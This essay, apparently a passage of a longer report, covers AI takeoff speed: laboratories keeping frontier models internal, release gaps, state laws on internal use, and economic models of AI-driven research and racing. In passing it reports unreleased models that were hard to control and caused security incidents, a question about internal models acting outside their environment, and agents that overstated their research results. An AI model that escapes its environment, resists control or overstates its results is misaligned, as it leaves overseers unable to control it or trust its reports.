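Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz equates this to about a month of progress, though he suspects this understates the difference. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Model 2's advantage therefore seems to have been larger in AI research, the skill that matters most for building the next model, than in general ability. Anthropic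 was less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements.

OpenAI also held back a model that summer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that the company was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra over possible "critical" hacking abilities. On September 1, OpenAI said Astra had reached the "critical" threshold. It still planned to release the model broadly, but would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

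### From first use to release

Companies seldom say when they start using a model, so most release gaps are rough estimates or minimums.

| Model | Earliest known date inside the company | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, when training ended | March 2023 | 7 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026, when staff began using it | April 7, 2026, to partners only | 6 weeks |
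| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | June 9, 2026, when the public got Fable 5 | 15 weeks |
| Model 2 | By July 15, 2026 | None planned | No end date |
| GPT-6 Astra | By August 14, 2026 | After September 1, 2026 | At least 18 days |

The 15-week gap applies only to subjects that Fable 5 doesn't block. The public still had only an older model for hacking and some kinds of AI development after the June release.

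The public waited 15 weeks for a model like Mythos Preview, about half as long as the seven months it waited for GPT-4, but AI was improving faster in 2026. The Epoch index was rising by about 8 points a year before GPT-4's release and about 14 points a year in 2026. At those rates, it rose a little under 5 points during the first wait and about 4 during the second. By this rough measure, the public was about as far behind the laboratories both times.

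The gap may have grown since. The Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that both companies had models far more powerful than those they had released. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' debates said that many employees no longer thought these models could be safely released. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to control.

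Employees at AI companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and even whether to train new ones. One idea was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

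The sources were anonymous, and "far more powerful" is imprecise, but some of the models' work is public. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce hundreds of other proofs. Unreleased models also caused several serious security incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. People outside the laboratories therefore get some warning that strong models exist, but businesses, governments and safety researchers get little practice with the technology because they can't use these models.

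### How steady progress can look like a jump

Christiano's argument holds only if people sell and use the weaker systems as well as build them. If a laboratory keeps its best models to itself, outsiders may see nothing between an ordinary chatbot and a system that can do most intellectual work, even if each model is only slightly better than the last. The intermediate systems also earn nothing directly, so the laboratory has to pay for their successors with income from older products or with investors' money.

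Whether the public sees a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense depends on what happens to the pace of research in the meantime. Suppose that a laboratory's best model is public today. The laboratory then releases nothing for a certain time, while its research runs at some multiple of the old speed. When it finally releases its latest model, the public record moves ahead of the old trend by

discontinuity = (research speed-up − 1) × delay

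If research hasn't sped up, releasing a model after a two-year delay gives the public two years of progress at once. This is abrupt for users, but it only returns public progress to its old trend, so the discontinuity is zero. If research runs ten times as fast, the same delay brings 20 years of progress at the old rate, a discontinuity of 18 years. Progress inside the laboratory may have been smooth throughout.

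Secrecy also affects who gets the speed-up, because only the owner benefits from a model kept internal. When a laboratory sells a model that is good at AI research, rivals can use it to speed up their own work. They can also study its behavior and train on its outputs, as companies did with earlier reasoning models. Anthropic's filter on frontier AI development works partly like keeping a model internal, since customers can use Fable 5 for most things but not for the work most likely to help them overtake Anthropic. Anthropic says the filter is for safety, but it restricts competitors whatever its purpose.

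### The *AI 2027* scenario

*AI 2027* is a detailed fictional forecast that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. The leading company in the story, OpenBrain, concentrates on AI that can do AI research. Other American companies start three to nine months behind. In January 2027 OpenBrain decides not to release a model called Agent-2. It cites the model's dangers, but it also wants to concentrate on its own research. The only people who know what Agent-2 can do are a small group of employees and officials, and Chinese spies. The spies steal the model in February.

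The table gives the speed-ups in algorithmic progress that the authors assumed. The last column applies the formula above to a delay of 15 weeks, the time the public waited for a model comparable to Mythos Preview.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's best model | Assumed speed-up | Discontinuity after a 15-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times | 7 or 8 weeks |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times | 7 months |
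| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times | 10 months |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 times | 14 years |

The same delay matters far more at the end of the scenario than at the beginning, when it is almost harmless. Only the last row exceeds the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts used in much of its historical work. In the scenario, the public gets a smaller version of Agent-3 in July 2027, about four months after OpenBrain builds the original, and learns about Agent-4 in October from a leaked memo. By then the leading Chinese project is only two months behind, but OpenBrain makes about eight years of ordinary algorithmic progress in that time.

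These speed-ups are assumptions, so the scenario isn't evidence that they will happen. In June 2026 Anthropic said it had not seen AI produce a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. That is consistent with a speed-up like the 1.5 in the table's first row, but not with any of the later figures.

In late 2025 the authors published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than their original model had. When they graded their forecasts for 2025, they found that progress on the measurable ones had run at about two-thirds of the predicted pace. In spring 2026 they moved their dates somewhat earlier. These changes affect when the speed-ups might begin more than the argument about secrecy.

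Reality also differs from the scenario, in which the company holding models back, OpenBrain, has a clear lead over its American rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly tied in public, and both keep stronger models private, so outside observers cannot tell which company is ahead internally.

### Revenue, rivals and leaks

A laboratory that withholds a model loses some revenue, but it can still sell its other models. Anthropic sold Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 while it restricted Mythos Preview, so it lost only the extra amount that customers would have paid for a better model. The loss would be much larger if a competitor released a better model and took those customers.

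That threat is weaker when competitors have the same reasons for caution. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalizing a similar model in April and planned to offer it only to a small set of companies. Anthropic had a close rival, as Christiano would expect, but the rival didn't release its model to the public.

Developers of open-weight models limit how long leading laboratories can keep abilities to themselves. If these developers stay four to eight months behind, the public will get comparable abilities within that time, whatever the leaders do. But they learn partly from products they can buy and test, so they may fall further behind if the leaders stop selling their best models.

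A company must also divide its computing power between researchers and customers, because a chip running a model for one can't serve the other at the same time. While AI adds little to research, selling access is the obvious use for the chip. If a thousand copies of an internal model could bring the next model forward by months, the company might earn more in the long run by turning customers away. The financial incentive to release a model is therefore strongest while AI helps only modestly with research, and may disappear just as the feedback loop becomes strong.

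Leaks make it hard to hide that a model exists. In late March 2026, Fortune reported on a draft announcement of Mythos that Anthropic had mistakenly left publicly accessible. Employees had been using the model for only about a month. The November report on stronger models came from insiders.

A rough calculation shows why this happens. If each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of revealing it in a given month, then

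chance of a leak in a month = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

where n is the number of people who know. For 1,000 employees the chance is 63%, while for a team of 20 it is 2%. A company that wants most of its researchers to use a model should therefore expect word to get out. The position changes if AI agents do most of the research, because far fewer people need access. And a leak about a model's existence may say little about its abilities, which even the company may find hard to measure.

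### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one of the few laws that deal directly with internal use. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that covers their own use of their models and the risk that a model will evade oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

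Those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. A company must publish a report on a model only when it deploys it, which SB 53 defines as making it available to third parties. Giving Mythos Preview to partners would count as deployment, but using Model 2 inside Anthropic would not. The law also requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protects employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks.

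New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach closely, including on internal use, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. Neither state's law requires a company to tell the public that an internal model exists or how capable it is. Officials may get some warning that the public doesn't, but that warning depends heavily on the company's own assessment.

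The public learned about Model 2 because Anthropic's policy commits it to publishing regular risk reports. The August report covered events up to the middle of July. A month's delay matters little now, but with the fifty-fold speed-up in *AI 2027*, it would leave readers behind by about four years of progress at today's pace.

Legislators can ask companies for more information, but companies don't always answer. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar complained that the company had not fully answered most of the office's questions. One of these was how many times in the past year an internal model had acted outside the environment it was supposed to stay in.

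### The government's request for secrecy

Governments can also add to the secrecy. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported for Axios that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately with the Trump administration since the summer. They had told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

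According to VandeHei, the administration asked the companies to pause this work, and it isn't clear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report that the NSA also wanted any further research confined to a small team working closely with the agency. Keeping the team small is sensible if each additional person who knows makes a leak more likely. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) describes how, on December 8, the NSA pushed back on the reports of a pause.

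Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gave their own account in a joint statement on December 5, which did not mention a pause. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and didn't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. They said they had told the government promptly and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

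Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described how researchers using Mythos Preview had found better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack threatened any system in use. The companies became more secretive when the findings became more dangerous, which suggests that outsiders may learn least about the most important abilities.

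The episode also offers a rare comparison of the companies' internal models. Two laboratories separately made similar discoveries within a few months, and a third was making some progress in the same direction. The public heard nothing for months. The timing is consistent with no laboratory having a long lead in this field, but the gap can't be calculated because the companies refused to give dates.

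The government's role extends beyond cryptography. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people realize, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. A company may therefore have to keep a model internal even if it wants to sell it. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) had already reported in June that investors were complaining about such decisions and wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case control over who could use the best models. Even if the government's restrictions applied equally to every American laboratory, they wouldn't stop a foreign one from reaching the same abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point in their statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries.

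## AI that does AI research

A laboratory that reserves its best model for its own researchers expects the model to speed up their work. If it does, better AI makes research faster, and faster research produces better AI. This feedback loop could make takeoff short even if no new system is far ahead of the last one. It may also weaken the forces that gradualists expect to keep takeoff slow. A rival a few months behind matters less when a few months of research produce much more progress, and a company has less reason to sell a model that it could use to develop the next one.

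### Christiano's shrinking intervals

In his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano described the loop as a series of doublings in the speed of AI research. Once AI had made the whole field twice as fast, it might need only six more months to double the speed again, and then three. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 / (1 − ½) = 24 months

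Research is only twice as fast at the halfway point, but a thousand times as fast with less than a day left. No real process could finish the series, because it takes time to train models and build chip factories. But the arithmetic shows how a process without any jumps can do most of its accelerating in the last few months.

Christiano expected the loop to start slowly because he thought AI would take over research from people when it could make progress about as fast as they do. If it were much faster at that moment, it would have taken over sooner. So the first doubling that AI drives should take about as long as the last one that people drove.

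Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could compare the two speeds in this way. Cotra, who took part in the discussion, suggested a clearer way to put the disagreement. A very weak AI working alone would never improve itself to superintelligence, but at some level of ability, the time it needs to do so becomes finite. Yudkowsky expects that time to be short from the start, while Christiano expects it to be long at first and then to fall by about half each year. If it started at 16 years, for example, people could watch it fall to one year over the next four years. Christiano agreed that this was probably their main disagreement.

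The shrinking intervals also show why Christiano thought a fast takeoff very likely if people declined to use AI for research and then suddenly started. Suppose they keep AI out of research for four years, while their own work doubles its capability each year. AI is then 16 times as capable when they start using it for research. On Christiano's schedule, the next doubling takes about three weeks, and all the remaining doublings, including that one, take about six. The takeoff ends about two years later than it would have without the delay, but it is far more abrupt.

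Competition usually prevents such a delay, because a company that waits falls behind those that don't. The leading laboratories already use AI throughout their research. But Anthropic's filters stop outside customers from using Fable 5 to build frontier AI. If Anthropic later removed those filters, its customers would gain several models' worth of research help at once.

### What happens to a lead

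Competition is less effective at keeping companies level once the loop is running. If capability follows the same schedule as research speed, it reaches 24/(24 − t) times its starting level after t months. A follower on the same path, using only its own AI, is then behind by a factor of

leader's advantage = 1 + lead in months / months left

| Months left | Leader's capability | Advantage from a one-month lead | Advantage from a six-month lead |
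|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 times the start | 1.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 | 4 times | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 3 | 8 times | 1.3 times | 3 times |
| 1 | 24 times | 2 times | 7 times |

A follower stays within a factor of two of the leader only while its lag is shorter than the time the leader has left before the end. A developer four to eight months behind, like the makers of the best open-weight models, would fall outside that range when the leader still had four to eight months left. Two companies eight days apart, as Anthropic and OpenAI were in November 2026, would stay within it until the last eight days. A follower could stay close for longer if it could buy the leader's model or copy its methods.

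### Davidson's compute-centric model

Christiano's intervals were a sketch. Davidson tried to estimate them from data on spending, chips and algorithms. The model's central quantity is effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how well the software uses it:

effective compute = quality of software × calculations per dollar × dollars spent

An algorithm that gets the same result from half as many calculations doubles effective compute, just as doubling the number of chips would. Davidson's best guess is that training an AI that can do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one that can do 20% of them. He considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

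The range is so wide because the evidence conflicts. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. Training a language model three times as large takes about ten times as much computing power, so the gap might be only tenfold. But training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computing power as training GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that crossing the gap would take two more improvements of that size, or about 100,000 times as much. The gap could also be small because businesses have arranged most jobs around one person who does all the connected tasks. An AI that can usefully take over a fifth of such a job may not be much weaker than one that can take over all of it.

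Davidson models the effect of profit through investment. He assumes that investors "wake up" when AI can do about 6% of tasks. After that, research effort on software grows by 25% a year, world spending on AI chips doubles every three years, and the largest training run uses a rising share of those chips. In the model, AI takes about five years to go from doing 20% of tasks to doing 100%, compared with about 12 years if it never helped with research. The three-year median comes from thousands of simulations in which Davidson varied the inputs.

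According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson expected investors to sharply increase spending on AI around 2034. They did so years earlier, and four companies plan to spend more than $700 billion in 2026. In Davidson's model, this brings AGI closer but also removes one source of a very fast takeoff, because companies that expand early can't make the same expansion in a rush later. He estimated in 2023 that the largest training run could grow 1,000 to 10,000 times by using a larger share of the world's chips. He expected that by 2030 it could grow only 10 to 100 times this way.

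That room for expansion also makes takeoff faster if AGI is easy to train. The gap can't be larger than the distance from existing models to AGI, and laboratories could cross much of a small gap by buying more chips. A separate post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, gives Davidson's own probabilities for his usual estimate of the computing AGI requires and for one 100,000 times lower.

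| Time from 20% to 100% of tasks | If AGI takes about 10³⁶ calculations with 2020 algorithms | If it takes about 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 90% |

These probabilities include some chance of a jump, but even if progress is continuous, Davidson puts the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year at about 15%. A wide gap between 20% and 100% makes takeoff slower, but it also brings AGI sooner, because AI that is useful for research arrives earlier and helps build later systems.

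### How partial automation speeds up research

If AI takes over a fraction x of research tasks, Davidson's model puts the immediate speed-up between two limits:

1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³

The lower limit assumes that people move to the tasks that AI can't do, while AI only keeps pace with them on the rest. The upper limit assumes an unlimited supply of AI workers, held back only by the tasks that people still do. Automating 20% of the work gives a speed-up of 1.25 to 2 times, automating half gives 2 to 8 times, and automating three-quarters gives 4 to 64 times.

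Most of the benefit therefore comes when AI takes over the last few kinds of task. Davidson expected that by the time AI could do 20% of the tasks in the economy, it would have automated 20% to 40% of AI research, making that research about 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. Physical limits slow the later stages, since even unlimited AI workers need chips for their experiments.

### Returns to software research

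Whether the loop keeps accelerating depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Davidson estimated that each time the total research ever done on AI software doubles, the quality of the software doubles about 1.25 times. This number is called r.

While people do the research, higher returns and faster-growing investment have the same effect:

growth of software quality = r × growth of total research

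With r at 1.25 and total research growing by 25% a year, software improves by about 31% a year and doubles every 2.2 years. In a simple version of the model without AI researchers, the last thousandfold increase in effective compute takes about seven and a half years. Doubling either r or the growth rate of software research would cut that to about five and a half years.

The two stop being interchangeable when AI does the research. Better software then lets the same chips do more research, so the loop supplies its own growth in effort even if investment stays flat. But it accelerates only if r is greater than 1. On a fixed stock of chips,

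length of each doubling compared with the one before = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table shows how long software would take to improve about a thousandfold, or by ten doublings, if the first took a year.

| Returns, r | Length of each doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer than the last | 53 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years |
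| No diminishing returns | 50% shorter | 2 years |

Christiano's sequence of 12, 6 and 3 months is the last row, which assumes that research never gets harder. With Davidson's estimate of 1.25, the loop accelerates much more gradually.

Even a loop that is slowing down could get a long way in a short time if it started fast. Astral Codex Ten reproduces an example in which doubling the quality of software takes 4 million researcher-years by the time AGI arrives, 100 times as much as today. But the computers that trained the AGI could run 100 million copies of it, which could do that work in about two weeks. The example rounds this up to a month. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings take less than six months when r is 1.25, and about four and a half years when r is 0.7.

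Davidson ranks the seven inputs that most affect the length of takeoff. Returns to software research come fourth, after the computing power AGI requires, the size of the gap, and how much adding researchers makes them get in each other's way. The growth of investment isn't on the list.

Estimates of r are still rough. Davidson assumed that AI software doubles in quality every two and a half years, although most measurements in particular fields gave one to two years. If those measurements are right and the figures for research effort stay the same, r is between about 1.6 and 3.1. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concludes from the empirical evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. But past researchers had more chips to experiment with every year. If some of their progress came from the extra chips, r would be lower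 for AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips.

Burtsev (2026) notes in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* that existing data do not separate how much AI speeds up AI research from how quickly that research gets harder. Separating the two would require measuring how much a better AI speeds up the development of its successor, over several generations of models.

### Laboratories that feed each other's progress

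Burtsev's own model combines these unknowns in a single number:

R = χa / σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing and makes it into the next model, and σ is how much harder research becomes as AI improves. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, a is 3, χ starts at 0.5 and σ starts at 2, so R is 0.75 and each gain leads to a smaller one. If laboratories raised χ to 0.8 by making better use of what AI produces, R would be 1.2 and gains would grow.

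R works much like the multiplication factor of a nuclear reactor, but progress doesn't visibly jump when R passes 1. Gains can multiply by no more than R in each development cycle, however much companies spend. If R is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, an extra gain takes at least 1.9 years to double. Spending more speeds up progress whether R is above or below 1, but it doesn't push R past 1. The acceleration may not last, because R falls again as research gets harder.

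In this model, stronger feedback shortens the time from AGI to superintelligence much more than it shortens the time to AGI. Compared with no feedback, the strongest feedback Burtsev tried cuts the time to AGI from 24 years to 4.5, and the time from AGI to superintelligence from 72 years to less than six months.

Burtsev then considers several research groups that learn from each other. Suppose that each of three laboratories turns a gain of 1 into a further gain of 0.6 for itself and 0.3 for each of the others. Alone, each has an R of 0.6, so its successive gains shrink. But if all three make a gain of 1, each then gets 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.2, so their progress accelerates.

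Burtsev compares three ways of organizing research.

| | Closed laboratories | Open ecosystem | Global competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort, compared with the baseline | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Delay before a gain helps further research | 0.3 years | 0.5 years | 1 year |
| Exchange between groups | Weak | Strong | Weaker than in the open case, and uneven |
| Time until the first AGI | 10.4 years | 9.8 years | 9.0 years |
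| AGI to superintelligence | 6.1 years | 2.8 years | 4.4 years |
| Total | 16.5 years | 12.6 years | 13.4 years |

Groups under global competition reach AGI first because they make 50% more effort than those in the open ecosystem. That advantage stays the same, while feedback builds up as AI improves. After AGI, the open groups gain more from each other's work, and gain it twice as quickly, so they overtake the competing blocs and reach superintelligence about ten months earlier.

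These results depend heavily on numbers that Burtsev chose as illustrations. The 24-year baseline comes from expert surveys, and the positions of AGI and superintelligence on the model's scale are arbitrary. Each scenario also changes the effort, the delay and the amount of exchange together, so comparing scenarios can't show how much each factor contributes. The order in which the scenarios reach AGI is especially sensitive to the chosen numbers. The time required falls roughly in proportion to effort, so if the open groups worked at 0.9 times the baseline effort instead of 0.8, they would reach AGI in about 8.7 years, before the competing blocs.

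The model's mechanism is more credible than its dates, and it supports Bostrom's view that openness keeps competitors close together but shortens the takeoff. The model provides no evidence about whether progress will jump, because it assumes that progress is smooth.

### Inventing methods and carrying them out

In the models above, AI must do nearly all of research, including coming up with ideas. Epoch AI tested this in October 2026 by asking AI agents to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the agents had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the human method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, even though they used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. Both also overstated their results. Two newer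 models did better but still fell short of the human method. They already knew about it, so their scores are weaker evidence of inventiveness.

One method is a small sample, but other tests had similar results. In July 2026 a group of researchers gave agents two research questions that people had already answered in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents try to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model, starting from 3,290. The human record was 2,600. Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but no agent found a fundamentally new method.

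AI is already much more useful for carrying out research that people have planned. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how OpenAI's model handled the later stages of another model's training after fairly vague instructions. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measured the benefit to human researchers in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It gave people eight hours to make a training program run faster, randomly assigning them either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

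That figure compares two AI models, so the speed-up over working without AI could be larger. But the study was a pilot with a single task, and the task's goal was easy to measure, which suits AI well. AI might help much less with choosing a research question or interpreting an ambiguous result.

### Speed-ups inside the laboratories

OpenAI's agents do 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours its researchers work, according to company figures reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In June 2026 the agents were still doing less work than the researchers. Researchers in the top tenth by usage each use more than $7,000 worth of AI output a day, at the prices customers pay.

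If an agent's workday were as useful as a person's, and agents could do every kind of task, OpenAI would have about four times as much research labor as its staff alone provide. But that wouldn't necessarily make progress four times as fast, because some of the agents' work fails or repeats what others have done, and experiments have to wait for chips. The tasks that are hardest to automate also take up a growing share of researchers' time, according to Help Net Security.

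Anthropic's figures show that such counts can be misleading. The Decoder reports that, by the company's account, people now make fewer than a tenth of the decisions about research direction. If that meant AI had automated 90% of the work, Davidson's formula would imply research at least ten times as fast. Yet in June Anthropic had not seen even a sustained doubling of its pace. The remaining human decisions may be the most important ones, or computing power may limit how quickly anyone can test ideas. Anthropic said that AI could not yet design its own successor without human help, but that this ability "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

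The evidence is consistent with a feedback loop that is running but weak, though it doesn't show how long the loop will stay weak. In Davidson's formula, the last tasks are the most valuable to automate, and inventing new methods appears to be among them. An AI that suddenly became good at inventing methods could speed up research sharply, even if its general test scores rose no faster than before.

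### Selling the model or using it

In 2022, Christiano predicted that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year or more in other fields. His median estimate was around $1 trillion. So far, the revenue has come first, as he expected. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn a little over $100 billion a year, their products are probably worth more than that to customers, and neither company has announced a sustained doubling in the pace of AI research.

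Davidson also takes the opposite order seriously. He thinks a laboratory able to automate its own research might prefer improving its best model to selling it. He gives a 15% chance that AI will add less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy before some AI could disempower humanity. AI could add $3 trillion by doing only about 6% of cognitive tasks, and he expects an AI capable of disempowering humanity to be able to do more than 60% of them. In that case, the economy would be using a small part of what AI could do, because the technology had advanced too fast, customers had been slow to adopt it, or laboratories had kept it for research. Once automated research ran out of easy improvements, the laboratories would have a strong reason to sell, and the economic impact could then come extremely fast.

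Competition offers some protection, because Davidson also expects other companies to specialize in selling AI while the leaders concentrate on research. The public could then still use weaker systems before the strongest ones arrived. But on Christiano's schedule, customers of a company six months behind the leader would be using AI with a third of the leader's capability three months before the schedule ends, and a seventh of it one month before.

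## Racing and coordinated laboratories

The companies that keep weaker AI on the market are also racing each other. More rivals narrow the gap between the best system and the next best, as the lead-time formula showed. They also give each laboratory a reason to hurry, which shortens the time from AGI to superintelligence. Economists have studied this second effect since the 1970s, mostly with models of firms racing for a patent.

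### Races for a patent

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, imagined n identical firms competing for a prize that goes only to the first to make a discovery. Each firm pays a sum x at the start, which buys it a constant success rate h(x) per year. Then

expected time to the discovery = 1 / (n × h(x))

When more firms join the race, each spends less because its chance of winning falls. The discovery still comes sooner on average because the extra firms more than make up for the lower spending. For example, two firms that each have a success rate of 0.2 a year would take 2.5 years on average to make the discovery, while four firms that each cut their rate to 0.15 would take 1.7 years. The result assumes that firms succeed or fail independently, and that when one firm spends a little more, the others cut back only slightly. Loury also found that firms spend more than is best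 for society because they duplicate each other's work.

In a reformulation also called *Market Structure And Innovation*, Lee and Wilde (1980) assumed that firms pay for research continuously until one of them wins. In their model, a new rival lowers each firm's expected costs as well as its expected reward, and each firm spends more instead of less.

*A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) models a research race in which the losers can copy the winner. If a perfect patent rules out copying, adding rivals makes every firm do more research, but without one it may make them do less. In the paper's simplest example without a patent, the winner and its imitators each earn 4P/(n + 1)², where n is the number of firms and P is what a patent would have been worth. Two firms would each get 44% of P and five would each get 11%, so each firm does less research as rivals join.

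AI has features of all three models. Anthropic can't cancel most of its main computing contracts, which resembles the upfront payment in Loury's model, but laboratories can stop paying for other things if they fall behind. Laboratories also copy each other within months. By Reinganum's reasoning, secrecy speeds up the race because it protects the winner's reward much as a patent would.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) noted in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that AI companies might compete to stay ahead in a race with no finish line. The pressure to hurry would then be strongest when companies were close together, and a company far ahead could more easily slow down for safety.

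### Three laboratories and a shared danger

In the patent models, the discovery can't hurt the firms that make it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds that possibility. The model has three laboratories, and takeoff runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses one fixed share of its computing power for making AI more capable. Safety research gets 5% and customers get the rest. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out the value of all three, so each one maximizes

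chance of no catastrophe × discount for delay × (company's value + prize × chance of winning it)

The prize is commercial leadership. Finishing a year before a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds against that rival by 2.5.

Slowing down helps because safety knowledge builds up over time. In the model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by 64%. But a slower laboratory also spends longer at each stage, which adds some danger back. Gan combines the two effects in a cumulative hazard H, where

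chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

A laboratory that finishes a month earlier raises its expected payoff by 2.75%. The shorter wait accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, and better odds of winning account for the other 2.5. A laboratory that slows down alone removes only a third of the danger that all three could remove together, so it accepts a month's delay only if the same delay by all three would cut H by at least 0.083. Someone choosing for the whole industry would delay all three for a cut of at least 0.0025, because one of them will still win the prize and only the longer wait reduces the payoff.

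| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
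| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The racing laboratories all finish at the same time, so none of them gains the head start it was racing for. Competition also makes takeoff much shorter than it would be under a common rule.

### Assumptions and results

The first row of the table contains assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Gan also assumed the 50% share, then adjusted how much a head start matters until racing laboratories would choose that share. The model derives how the outcome changes under a common rule, without the prize, or with a different number of laboratories. Because it starts from these assumptions, it can't be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

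Much of the benefit depends on a very long delay. With a 12-month limit, the rule lowers the risk by 28 percentage points, compared with 69 without a limit. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the unlimited rule lowers it to 3.8%.

Gan also assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive at every stage. If safety knowledge didn't build up at all, slowing down would only lengthen the exposure to danger, and even the best common rule would be full speed. The effect of adding laboratories also depends on Gan's assumptions that each new one has its own full supply of chips and that the industry's total danger stays the same at any given research share. If each new laboratory added its own danger instead, laboratories might do less research as their number grew, although the total risk would still rise in the cases Gan calculated.

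In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In Burtsev's model, however, open research groups passed from AGI to superintelligence faster than closed ones. The results differ because Burtsev fixed how hard each group works, whereas Gan let laboratories choose. Sharing makes each hour of research more productive but reduces the reward for doing it. Gan's result requires complete and immediate publication, and the model leaves out foreign rivals who could read the findings and keep racing.

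### What rivals can observe

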